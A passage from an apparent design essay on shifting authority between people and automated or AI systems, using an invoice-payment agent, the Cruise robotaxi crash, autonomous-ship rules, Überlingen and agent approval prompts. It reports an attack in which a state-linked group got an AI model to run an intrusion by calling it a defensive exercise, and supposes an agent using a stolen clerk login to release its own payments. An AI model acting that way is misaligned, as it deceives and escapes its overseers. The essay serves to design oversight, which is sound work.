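These figures assume that the checking software finds every error. If it finds only half, an agent with a true error rate of 4% appears to have a rate of 2%, and the rule of three fires on 32% of days instead of 77%. The figures also assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful. When a supplier changes its bank account, all of that supplier's invoices may go wrong together, so a single cause can trigger the rule. The company should still demote the agent on such a day, because money is going to the wrong place. Before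 the agent is promoted again, a guard should check whether the errors shared one cause.

Choosing a threshold also determines how much authority the agent has in practice, so *Human–AI Handovers* calls the choice political. It proposes a committee that would set the thresholds, review them regularly, for example every quarter, and settle disputes about whether a trigger fired properly.

### Rapid switching

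A threshold can also make a system change state repeatedly when the measured value stays close to it. Suppose the company let the invoice agent return to Limited automatically after any day in Advisory with fewer than three errors in 100 drafts. This rule is only an illustration, since it would give the agent authority without anyone's approval. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would leave Limited on 32% of its days there and return on 68% of its days in Advisory. It would change state about 109 times in a working year of 250 days, and the clerks would have to check each morning whether anyone needed to read the payments.

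Engineers have two standard ways to keep a system from switching repeatedly between states. *Hysteresis* sets different thresholds for leaving a state and returning to it, so that a small fluctuation cannot undo a change. A *minimum dwell time* requires the system to stay in a state for a set period before leaving. Both methods help the 2% agent, but they also have drawbacks.

| Rule for returning to Limited | Changes of state per year | Share of days in Limited |
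|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three errors in a day | 109 | 68% |
| No errors in a day | 47 | 29% |
| No errors in a day, from the tenth day in Advisory | 25 | 16% |

If the company accepts a 2% error rate, the last rule wastes most of the agent's usefulness. If it needs a lower rate, the agent should not be in Limited, and the long stays in Advisory are an advantage.

*Human–AI Handovers* proposes the Dynamic Authority Reversal framework, in which a person leads, the AI leads, the two share the decision, or either has halted the work. Four classes of trigger move authority between these states: better performance by the AI, a need for human judgement of the context, a risk above a set limit, and an ethical or legal constraint. Central to the framework is hysteresis, which means that the AI gains and loses the lead at different thresholds. In one example, it takes the lead when its performance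 is 0.07 better than a baseline and gives it up only when the margin falls to 0.03. Between those values, whoever is leading continues to lead. The margin must also last, for example for 100 consecutive decisions or 24 hours, before the trigger fires.

This proposal comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its ten propositions are still untested. One predicts that a wider gap between the thresholds reduces switching but, past some point, leaves authority with the wrong party for too long. If the AI is right 92% of the time and the people 84%, with independent errors, the difference measured over 100 decisions each has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. That is more than the four-point gap between the example thresholds, so chance alone could move the measured margin across it. With 500 decisions each, the standard error falls to about two points.

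A minimum dwell time is safest on transitions that add permissions, because using one on transitions that remove permissions delays the removal, as in the Ericsson design.

### The Cruise collision

A misread measurement does more damage when the software uses it to choose between several responses. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's investigation and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

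Cruise's software selected the car's response based on the characteristics of a collision, including where on the car the impact occurred. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car stayed where it was after some collisions and pulled over out of traffic after many others. To locate the impact, the software used the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. According to Exponent, the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg just before the impact. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, so the car began an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre that moves it to the edge of the road. Recording a frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop.

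The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. The software checked whether the car was in an acceptable stopping place, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the check failed to block the false trigger.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, then set off again 0.05 seconds later and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Her body resisted the movement, so the wheels turned by different amounts. 
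This difference put the software into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and that state stopped the car three seconds later. The degraded state is meant for malfunctions, but Exponent found no hardware failure behind the event. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent study of the published investigation, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet if the software had not entered that state.

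The pull-over was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal. Pulling over is reasonable after a scrape with another car, but here the collision had been misclassified, so pulling over caused a second injury. A designer can reduce this danger by choosing the response for the worst cause that the evidence allows, even when another cause is more likely, so that a car stays still if a person might be under it.

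Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote assistance staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. It had begun that manoeuvre a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for a person to veto it. Waiting has drawbacks, and Cruise had already clashed with the city over taxis that obstructed traffic and emergency crews, but a short wait does little harm.

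Ordinary driving was unlikely to expose the fault beforehand. Cruise, whose driverless permit California suspended on 24 October, estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If such collisions occur at random, the chance of at least one in five million miles is 5% to 39%. Cruise's software update would have kept the car stationary in this case, but to find the next such case, designers have to simulate wrong classifications on purpose.

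### Timeouts

A timeout fires when a set period passes without an expected event, but it does not show why the event didn't occur. If the finance director does not answer a request, for example, he may disagree, be busy, or never have seen it. The guard should therefore confirm, before the clock starts, that the request reached him. Only a reply to that request should stop the clock.

A timeout fires wrongly when the period is too short for a person to read, think and answer. It fails to fire when something other than the person stops or resets the timer. For example, if the director's email program sends an automatic receipt and the software counts it as a reply, the timer stops although nobody has read the message.

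The action a system takes when a timeout expires matters more than the timeout's length. In the radiology example in *Human–AI Handovers*, the AI's diagnosis goes on record unless the radiologist overrides it within 60 seconds. Silence therefore counts as consent, even if the radiologist was on the telephone and had not studied the image. In the European Train Control System, by contrast, the train brakes if the driver fails to acknowledge a change to Limited Supervision. A distracted person causes a delay if silence reduces the system's authority, but an unsupervised action if silence increases it. The choice is harder for a car that asks its driver to take over, because stopping in traffic is itself dangerous.

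Timeouts can also catch a decline that no other trigger detects. The Dynamic Authority Reversal framework gives every state a maximum dwell time, after which a person must review the arrangement. The preprint calls these limits "safe-exit timers". They prevent a system from staying in one state too long, whereas minimum dwell times prevent it from leaving too soon. For the invoice agent, permission to pay could expire after 20 working days, or 2,000 payments, unless the director renewed it. If he forgot, the agent would drop to Advisory and the clerks would release its payments by hand. Shorter timers give more assurance but take up more of the reviewers' time, and a reviewer with too many renewals will start approving them unread.

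### Loss of contact

When contact fails, even an alert operator cannot give the system an order. A drone pilot on the ground controls the aircraft through a radio connection, the command and control (C2) link. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes it as the only connection that lets the pilot manage the flight safely (ITU, 2023). Interference or weak signals can interrupt it at any moment. To be useful, the aircraft must keep flying through brief interruptions, but it cannot wait indefinitely for the link to return, because nobody would be in charge of the flight.

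Under aviation rules, the effect of an interruption to a remotely piloted aircraft's command and control (C2) link depends on how long it lasts. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Part 10F Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2022) defines an interruption to include a link that is dead, too slow, intermittent or delivering data of inadequate integrity. The aircraft is in a "decision state" while the interruption is shorter than a set "decision time". If the interruption lasts longer, international standards require the aircraft to enter a Lost C2 Link state, according to ITU.

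The decision time involves the same trade-off as the error threshold. Suppose the clerks' console sends the invoice agent a signal every ten seconds, and the network loses 1% of the signals at random. If one missing signal suspended the agent, it would stop unnecessarily during 45% of its ten-minute batches. Requiring two missing signals in a row would reduce this to about 0.6%, and requiring three to about 0.006%, although real outages come in bursts, which would make both figures higher. Waiting for three missing signals takes about 30 seconds, during which the agent sends five more payments. The timer has to run on the agent's side of the connection, because a server that has lost contact can't deliver a stop order.

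An aircraft in flight can't simply be suspended like the invoice agent, so US air traffic control rules, as reproduced in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, require a plan made in advance. It should include at least the route, the altitudes, the points where the aircraft will circle, communications procedures, and points at which to end the flight if recovery isn't feasible. The plan may vary by aircraft and operation, so controllers must have it at hand in its simplest form. The purpose, according to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a guide for pilots, is predictable behaviour. The controller can clear other traffic out of the way only by knowing where the aircraft will go. Turning for home while the controller expected the aircraft to continue to its destination would create a hazard, even if either course was sensible on its own.

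The controller also has to know that the link has failed. Many drones signal this by switching their transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft on radar, to code 7400. CANSO's *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020), from the trade body for air traffic services, proposes international rules that reserve this code for lost links. Some older aircraft, such as the Global Hawk, instead transmit 7600, the code for a radio failure. Under US rules, controllers apply the same procedures to these aircraft, but a controller who sees 7600 must first work out whether it means a lost link or a radio failure.

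A predefined response to a lost connection can still be a bad one in busy airspace. A NASA study, *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, tests such responses by flying simulated drones into Fort Worth Alliance Airport among about 4,700 flights recorded on one day in January 2022. It sends eleven drones along each route at ten-minute intervals and counts the other aircraft that each drone comes too close to. Designers of software agents could test fallback states in a similar way, by replaying an ordinary day's work and cutting the connection at different moments.

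Ships pose the problem for longer periods. A ship can stop its engines, but it may then drift towards rocks or block a channel, so the best response changes along the route. The International Maritime Organization's (IMO) *MASS Code* for autonomous ships has separate sections on the fallback state and on contingency plans. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), the code has applied since 1 July 2026 to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, but it is not mandatory. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* states that the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore. If the link fails, a master ashore is therefore still responsible for a ship that he can't command and can influence only through the plan he approved beforehand.

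The system also needs a rule for when contact returns. If the link comes back for two seconds and fails again, the system could switch in and out of its fallback state, so the signal should hold steady for a while before anyone resumes control. Orders queued during the outage may arrive at once, and the system should discard any order to add permissions that predates the outage. An old stop order should still take effect, because the person who sent it may believe the system has been off since then.

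### The system's own judgement

The system itself can also supply evidence for a trigger, for example by reporting low confidence or flagging a case as unlike any it has processed before. This evidence is easy to collect and arrives before a supplier is paid the wrong amount. But it comes from the same software whose reliability is in question. If the invoice agent misreads a new invoice format, it may report as much confidence in the wrong amounts as it did in the right ones.

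An agent's self-assessment is a reasonable trigger for reducing its authority but a poor one for increasing it. A false report of doubt gives a person some unnecessary checking, while a false report of confidence removes the person who would have caught the mistake. *State machine* makes the same distinction. Its program starts no transitions by itself at present, but the developer plans to let it declare that the device is overheating or short of power. An outside controller would still give the orders to resume a mission afterwards. Weber and Taneja similarly bar their agent from promoting itself.

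In the radiology example in *Human–AI Handovers*, self-assessment can shift authority to the AI or back to the radiologist. The AI may lead on routine cases where its confidence is above 0.95, after an audit of 500 cases has shown that it is more accurate than the radiologist on cases of that kind. When a patient with an unusual history arrives, the AI reports a confidence of 0.97, which would have let the diagnosis through on its own, but a separate detector for unfamiliar cases suspends the diagnosis and the radiologist takes over. The audit makes relying on confidence more defensible, because somebody has compared the scores with actual results, but that comparison holds only for cases like those in the audit.

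A high confidence score can also be less reassuring than it seems. If the invoice agent were 95% sure of every payment, and its confidence were perfectly accurate, it would still make five errors per 100 payments on average, and the daily check would demote it on 88% of days.

Self-demotion also has drawbacks. *Human–AI Handovers* points out that a case that makes the AI uncertain may be just as hard for a person, so handing it over doesn't guarantee a better answer. An agent that doubts too readily will overload its reviewers. Anyone who learns what makes an agent suspend itself can also shut it down, for example by sending the company a batch of strange invoices. A daily limit on referrals would protect the reviewers, but cases above the limit should wait in a queue, because otherwise the agent could gain the authority to decide cases by reporting doubt about enough of them.

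The crew of an autonomous ship, on board or ashore, should be able to verify decisions that the system initiates and override them if necessary, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). To verify a transition that the system triggered, people need the readings behind it as well as the system's conclusion. In the Cruise collision, the system classified the event as a "side impact", but the car's left-hand camera showed the pedestrian's legs from the collision until the car finally stopped.

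## Who may order a transition and who answers for it

The transition table shows one authorizing party when the finance director promotes the invoice agent from Advisory to Limited. But other people must also act before the agent can pay anything, and one of them could promote it without the director.

### The powers behind one promotion

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a preprint by staff of a Chinese security company, examines who can cause an action rather than who may approve it. The six powers it describes apply to the promotion as follows, assuming the payments manager writes the review of the agent's drafts.

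| Power | Holder | What the holder does |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | Payments manager | Asks the director for the promotion |
| Permit | Finance director | Signs the order |
| Constrain | Control software | Refuses the order if no review is on file |
| Reconfigure | System administrator | Can change the table, the software and the logins |
| Perform | Control software | Sets the state to Limited and lets the agent send payments |
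| Attest | Whoever runs the log | Records who ordered the promotion and when |

"Approval" usually means the director's signature. The signature permits the promotion, but the software can still block it. The administrator has no right to approve promotions but can rewrite that software.

To find people in the administrator's position, an analyst lists every route by which the action could happen, including updates, repairs and emergency procedures. The analyst then notes whose decisions each route needs. A group of parties X can cause an action if

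Req(w) ⊆ X for some feasible route w

where Req(w) is the set of parties whose decisions route w needs. Software that applies a fixed rule doesn't count as a party, but anyone who can change the software does.

The agent can be promoted in two ways. The ordinary route needs both the director and the payments manager, but the administrator can promote the agent alone by installing a version of the control software that skips the checks. If the company adds the auditor as a signatory, the ordinary route needs three people, but the administrator can still act alone. Having the auditor countersign every software update would do more good, since the administrator would then need the auditor's help.

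The preprint describes a similar case, a device that produces digital signatures. Normally one party sends the command and another controls the check and the signing. A third party controls updates and can install maintenance firmware and produce a signature without the other two.

A check can fail to bind someone in four ways: the person can alter its rule, supply everything it accepts, disable it, or go around it. The invoice agent's promotion rule lets a director supply everything it accepts, because its guard requires a written review without specifying who writes it. The director can write the review himself, without involving anyone else. If the agent got hold of a clerk's login, it could also go around the rule by releasing its own drafts while its official state was still Advisory.

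Counting signatures can overstate how many people have to agree. If the administrator can reset the passwords of both the director and the auditor, the administrator controls both signatures. The preprint treats parties under common control as one party.

The power to attest normally does not affect the recorded action, but it can affect a later one. The invoice agent can leave Suspended only if no earlier suspension remains unexplained. Anyone who can delete a suspension from the log or mark it as explained therefore helps decide whether the agent may resume.

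The method can't reveal a route that nobody listed, so the reliability of its answer depends on how complete the inventory is. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its main case is the company's own protocol. In that protocol, the ordinary route needs five independently controlled parties, but replacing a certificate reduces the number to three. The analysis does not establish whether anyone could bypass the final check in an installed system.

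### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Any payments clerk may stop the invoice agent, but only the finance director and an auditor together may resume it. Well-designed tables commonly let many people reduce a system's authority, allow only a few to restore it, and prevent the system from increasing its own authority.

The argument for letting any of several people stop an agent is that one person may miss a fault. Suppose that each of five clerks has a 30% chance of noticing a serious fault on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that the company catches the fault that day is 30% if only one of them can stop the agent, and 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if any of them can.

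Restoring an agent's authority is safer when the director and the auditor must both agree to it. If each would wrongly approve a faulty agent 10% of the time, both would do so only 1% of the time, assuming they look at the evidence separately. If the auditor only reads the director's summary, the chance of a joint mistake could be close to 10%.

A system that could expand its own authority would need nobody's agreement, and it might be wrong about what people have allowed. In an opinion piece for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Burak Oktenli describes a cyberattack that came to light in November 2025. A state-linked group got an AI model to carry out most of an intrusion against about thirty organizations by presenting the work as an authorized defensive exercise. Oktenli argues that a mechanism outside the model should decide whether the model may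 act, because an attacker can't talk that mechanism into granting permission.

Making the agent easy to stop also makes mistaken stops more likely. If each of the five clerks stops the agent by mistake on 0.5% of days, a mistaken stop happens on about 2.5% of days, or about six times in a working year of 250 days. If it takes five working days to resume the agent, review its drafts and promote it again, the agent spends about 30 working days a year out of Limited for no good reason. Managers might then urge the clerks to hesitate before stopping the agent, and the company would lose the protection it wanted. Someone with a stolen login could also stop payments on purpose.

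A company can make false stops less disruptive without making it harder to stop the agent. It could let a clerk hold one supplier's payments instead of the whole batch, and require the director and the auditor to investigate every stop on the same day. Letting the clerk who stopped the agent restart it would be quicker still, but a manager could then pressure the clerk to withdraw a justified stop.

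Stopping an autonomous system can be dangerous, for example when it is a ship or an aircraft. The case for letting anyone reduce a system's authority holds only if the system is safer with less authority. Designers therefore have to make the reduced-authority state safer before they give people stop buttons.

Under the code for autonomous ships, printed in annex 16 of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), a ship should have predefined fallback states for the failures its designers foresee. The owner should assess the risk of each fallback state, and none should create an intolerable risk. If the assessment shows a need, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time.

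### One master at a time

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the voluntary code as resolution MSC.595(111), with a later mandatory version in mind. The master, the person in command, stays responsible even when working ashore in a remote operations centre, and should have the means to intervene from there.

Several masters may be responsible during one voyage, but only one at a time. On a voyage from Rotterdam to Singapore, for example, a master in a Dutch centre could take the ship out to sea and a master in Singapore could bring it in. Before taking responsibility, the second master should have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the ship's situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. Under the code, the first master stays responsible until the second is ready.

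If anyone is on board, whether crew or not, the master should be on board too. So if two technicians board a ship that normally sails with no one on board to repair a pump at sea, command has to pass from the master ashore to a master who boards with them.

The code has separate rules for who is responsible and where control lies. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays on the ship and in the centre should show which. Remote operators may steer and keep watch, so the person at the controls need not be the master. The company has to document how it divides the tasks, and the ship's safety-management system should preserve the master's overriding authority.

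The IMO defines override as taking over functions that software or a remote operator is running. People should be able to override the navigation system from any location that can control navigation. The override mechanism should be simple, take effect immediately, and be independent of the system it overrides. Independence matters most, because an override button that sends its request through the faulty software may do nothing.

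The navigation software can't expand its own task. It may draw up a voyage plan, but it should not be able to use or change the plan until the master has checked and approved it.

Remote centres can lose authority faster than they regain it. If an intruder compromises a centre's security, a separate mechanism should cut its communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state or another secure location takes over. The centre gets its connection back only after someone confirms that it is secure. The invoice agent's table shows the same imbalance, but here it applies to the people who give the orders rather than the machine that receives them.

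The manning chapter allows each ship only one master at a time but does not limit how many ships a master may have. Instead, a centre needs a separate manning document for each ship, and national authorities approve a plan for sharing out the work. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authority may have to review the assumptions behind the original approval.

### A master without the means to act

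The danger in keeping a human master is that the master may hold the title without actually commanding the ship. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls this a "capability gap", in which the master is responsible for the ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to control it.

A master ashore knows only what the sensors detect and the screens display. He can act only as fast as the connection allows, and he depends on a company, a remote centre and software developers whom he may not command. If he needs three minutes to understand an alarm, a ship moving at 15 knots travels about 1.4 kilometres before he gives his first order.

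Leite Neves da Luz uses the duty to help people in danger at sea as an example of the problem. International law requires states to impose this duty on the masters of their ships. A master in a remote centre can turn the ship towards a lifeboat, but he can't lift anyone out of the water unless the ship has rescue equipment that works without a crew. The code calls for such equipment, but if the owner hasn't fitted it, naming a master doesn't help the people in the lifeboat.

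The criticism concerns what the code's wording can guarantee more than the wording itself. The code already calls for "ample time and sufficient information", for software whose behaviour operators can verify, and for data to be stored for at least 30 days so that investigators can reconstruct events. But it does not specify how many seconds are ample. Each national authority decides that when it approves a ship, and one authority may accept a margin that another would refuse.

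The code also does not settle legal liability. It establishes who must operate the ship safely, but not who pays for a collision or can go to prison for it. A master could therefore be responsible under the code while a court blamed the software developer, or the reverse.

IMO plans a trial period before it makes the code mandatory. Its committee is due to work on the framework for that period in December 2026. Work on the mandatory code is due to start in 2028, with adoption by July 2030 and entry into force in January 2032. Leite Neves da Luz wants the trials to include transfers of command between centres, poor connections, and overrides under time pressure. He also argues, rightly, that near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than routine voyages. A hundred uneventful crossings would show that the navigation software works in good conditions, but they would not show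 whether the master can take over when it fails.

### Liability that moves with the controls

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes responsibility for driving a car depend on whether a person or the software is in control. This differs from the approach at sea, where one master stays responsible whichever of them is steering.

The Act calls a person a "user-in-charge" if they sit where they could drive while an authorised self-driving feature is driving. While the feature is engaged, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, such as when it runs a red light. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car behaves. The user-in-charge keeps duties unrelated to driving, such as having insurance.

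The car can issue a "transition demand" for the user to take over. The user's protection continues for a set period after the demand and then ends, whether or not they have taken control. The Act also requires the car to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, so the company cannot just shift the blame to the user and let the car drive on.

The regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw its authorization. The company also commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information. But it does not take on the driver's criminal liability, so it does not face prosecution for careless driving when the car runs a red light. Injured people claim from the vehicle's insurer under a 2018 Act, and the insurer may then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

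This arrangement is fairer to the person in the seat, who could hardly be expected to supervise a car that the state has certified as self-driving. But it makes the exact moment of the transition far more important. The user is protected if a collision happens one second before the period ends, but may not be one second later. Courts will need a trustworthy record of when the demand went out, so who keeps that record matters as much as who controls the car. The company that holds it may also be the one that faces sanctions.

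The Act became law in May 2024, but the government is bringing it into effect in stages. In June 2025, the Department for Transport scheduled small passenger-service pilots to start in spring 2026 and full implementation for the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no court will have a chance to test the user's protection during 2026.

### Authority given in advance

Some systems have to act before anyone could answer a request for permission. A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in about 17 seconds. If a ship's crew had to report the missile and ask for permission to fire, the reply could come too late. Navies therefore let some defensive weapons fire by themselves once a commander has switched them into that mode.

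The US Department of Defense governs autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Most new weapons that select and attack targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. Some weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from these approvals, provided that an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people.

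The commander thus makes the decision earlier, when setting the area, the duration and the kinds of target. The directive requires the weapon to complete its attacks within limits that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. In a transition table, the trigger would be the incoming missile and the authorizing party the commander, under a standing order given hours before.

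Oktenli objects that human supervision can become a formality at this speed. In his view, a system that finishes an action before a person can intervene has in practice acted without authority, even though the commander is responsible for the consequences. This is a fair description when the commander was told that he could intervene and planned to do so, because he never had the chance to judge the action. It goes too far when the commander deliberately authorized a class of actions in advance, since he had already made a judgement, though one that may turn out badly.

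A commander's judgement about a class of cases may not be good enough for a particular case. An order to fire on fast objects approaching from the north may be sensible at noon but disastrous an hour later, if a damaged friendly aircraft returns from that direction. Short time limits help because the commander must renew the order in light of what has changed.

Oktenli also points out that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. Limits on single actions don't prevent this. If the invoice agent may pay up to €1,000 at a time, it can still pay a fraudulent €50,000 bill in 50 instalments. An advance authorization should therefore also limit the total, for example per supplier and per day.

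To deal with slow review, Oktenli would make the system wait for a fixed time before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorization arrives. This suits an attack on a target that will still be there tomorrow, but in missile defence, aborting lets the missile hit the ship. He would vary the system's freedom with the stakes, leaving low-risk, reversible steps to the machine and requiring a person to authorize a strike near protected civilian buildings. He argues for this design but offers no tests of it.

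### Überlingen

When two parties with valid authority give conflicting orders and one order is more cautious, the system can simply follow that one. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, use this principle in AgentBound, a design that checks each action an AI agent proposes against the agent's access rights, its owner's signed rules, and a description of what the action would do on the website or service concerned. Each check returns permit, review or deny, and the most restrictive result applies. For example, if the access rights forbid a payment, approval under the owner's rules cannot override the denial.

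The principle fails when neither order is more cautious than the other. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were flying at the same altitude on crossing courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and gives pilots instructions to climb or descend. The two units exchange signals so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

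The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and the main telephone system. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the aircraft would meet. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an instruction to climb to the Tupolev and an instruction to descend to the Boeing.

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew, who had already started descending, briefly discussed the contradiction between TCAS and the controller, then continued to descend after the controller repeated his order. The controller could not see either crew's TCAS instructions, and he did not register the Boeing crew's report that they were descending. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

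In their 2004 report, Germany's accident investigators criticized the staffing in Zurich and the rules on TCAS, which they found incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. A crew could therefore follow its manual and collide with an aircraft whose crew was following TCAS, even though either authority's orders would have been safe if both crews had obeyed them.

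Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided over Japan in January 2001, after one crew followed the controller's instruction instead of the conflicting one from TCAS. About 100 people were injured in the violent manoeuvre that avoided the crash, but the international rule did not change until after the Überlingen collision.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if it contradicts the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over, and is not responsible during that time for separating it from the other aircraft affected.

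The rule puts TCAS ahead of the controller, even though TCAS can be wrong, because TCAS coordinates both aircraft. The controller in Zurich had instructed only one and didn't know what the other was doing. Precedence should therefore go to the authority that can direct everyone involved, which need not be the most senior one or a human. The ranking also has to be set beforehand, because a crew with half a minute left can't work out which authority to trust.

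### Approval prompts

Developers of AI agents often rely on a simple rule that the agent must ask a person for approval. A programming agent, for example, may ask before it edits a file or runs a command. Each request makes the user an authorizing party for a few seconds, and a long task may involve dozens of requests.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. This rate alone does not show how carefully users review requests, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% if that share were harmless. Judging their attention would require knowing how many of the harmful requests they refuse.

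The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This may be a sensible change, but the data don't show whether users step in at the right moments, and the data come from the company that sells the product.

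A record of approvals is weak evidence that a clerk reviewed the invoice agent's drafts carefully. If the clerk approves 100 drafts, the log contains the same 100 approvals whether the clerk spent a minute or five seconds on each. A company could test how carefully the clerk reads by adding a few drafts with known errors, blocking them from reaching the bank, and counting how many the clerk rejects.

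People may also read permission requests more carefully if they get fewer of them. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to a restricted part of the computer, where it could work without asking, reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use. Someone with time to think sets the limits once, and Claude Code then asks only about actions outside them. That person takes on more responsibility, however, because nobody will review each action within the limits.

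### Starting work with no one present

Ordinary access systems are designed for a person who has recently logged in, but an agent that runs every night works when nobody is there to answer a prompt. A company could give the agent a permanent password, but the password would stay valid after the company's rules changed, and a thief could use it at any hour.

AgentBound replaces the permanent password with two levels of permission. The owner signs a *standing delegation*, which identifies the agent, limits what it may do and how often it may run, and sets an expiry date. The standing delegation only lets the control software create a short-lived *task delegation* for each run, and can't itself be used to carry out any action. Before creating a task delegation, the software fetches the current version of the owner's rules, and it ties the delegation to that version.

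For the invoice agent, the finance director could sign a standing delegation for 20 working days, with one batch a night and a ceiling of €1,000 per payment. Each night the software would create a task delegation that lasted ten minutes. If the director lowered the ceiling in his rules to €500 at 11 p.m., the new ceiling would apply to the 3 a.m. batch. If he revoked the standing delegation, the software could not create any more task delegations. A thief who copied a task delegation would have at most ten minutes to use it.

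AgentBound carries out an action only when every required approval is in place, so payments that need human review can't go out at night and have to wait until the clerks arrive. This is the safe outcome for most invoices, but a company with urgent nightly payments would be tempted to remove the review requirement, which would leave those payments unreviewed.

Automatic updating also applies when someone relaxes the owner's rules. The agent gets the looser version on its next run without a new signature on the standing delegation. A new rule could not raise the delegation's €1,000 ceiling, but it could drop the requirement that a person review payments to new suppliers. Whoever holds the key that signs the rules can therefore reconfigure the agent within the delegation's limits, and the company should guard that key as carefully as the delegation itself.

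The agent and the control service both sign a receipt for each action. The receipt records the delegation and the version of the rules that applied, so an auditor can use it to identify the owner who signed the delegation. That owner may since have changed jobs or left the company, but the delegation remains valid until it expires or someone revokes it. A company would need a rule that ends a person's standing delegations, or has a successor sign them again, when that person leaves.

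Kaul and colleagues have specified a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet published any results. The design also assumes that the agent can act only through the control service and that nobody has stolen the signing keys. If an invoice agent had a forgotten second route to the bank, AgentBound would not protect against what the agent did through it.

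## Handing control from one operator to another

In a handover, one party has to stop acting and another has to start, and each needs to know that the other has done its part. When a clerk stops the invoice agent, by contrast, the agent loses a permission that nobody else has to take over.

A complete handover has five steps: the operator in control offers to hand it over, someone checks that the receiver is ready, the receiver accepts, control transfers, and both sides confirm who now has it. In a transition table, the acceptance is the trigger and the receiver's readiness is the guard. The operator who made the offer keeps control until the transfer, even if the receiver never responds.

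Suppose the invoice agent is in Advisory, where a person must release each payment, and the morning clerk hands that job to the afternoon clerk at noon. The handover can fail by leaving a gap, when nobody has control, or an overlap, when both clerks do.

| Time | Sound handover | Gap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Morning clerk offers the job; afternoon clerk looks through the drafts | Morning clerk leaves a note and goes home | Morning clerk offers the job and keeps working |
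| 12:02 | Afternoon clerk accepts; software moves the power to release payments to the afternoon clerk's login | Afternoon clerk is still at lunch | Afternoon clerk starts releasing payments |
| 12:03 | Both screens show the afternoon clerk's name | Nobody is releasing payments | Both clerks release the same €800 draft |
| 13:00 | Payments are up to date | Afternoon clerk finds the note and a pile of drafts | Supplier has €1,600 |

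If the software stores a single name and lets only that clerk release payments, two clerks can't both have control. Preventing shared control is harder when the giver and receiver are separate machines that keep their own records and exchange messages over an unreliable link. No number of confirmations then lets both machines verify that they agree on who has control, because the one that sends the last message can't verify that it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem.

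The designer has to choose what happens when a message goes missing. If the operator handing over control stops as soon as it sends the offer, a lost offer leaves a gap in which no one has control. If it continues until it hears an acceptance, a lost acceptance causes an overlap in which both operators have control. A gap is better for payments, since an invoice paid late is easier to fix than one paid twice. In a moving vehicle a gap is usually worse, but an overlap is also dangerous. On Airbus jets with sidesticks, the flight computers add the two pilots' inputs together, so if one pilot pulls back while the other pushes forward, the inputs cancel out. A light and a recorded voice warn of this, and either pilot can press a button to take priority.

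### The pilots' exchange

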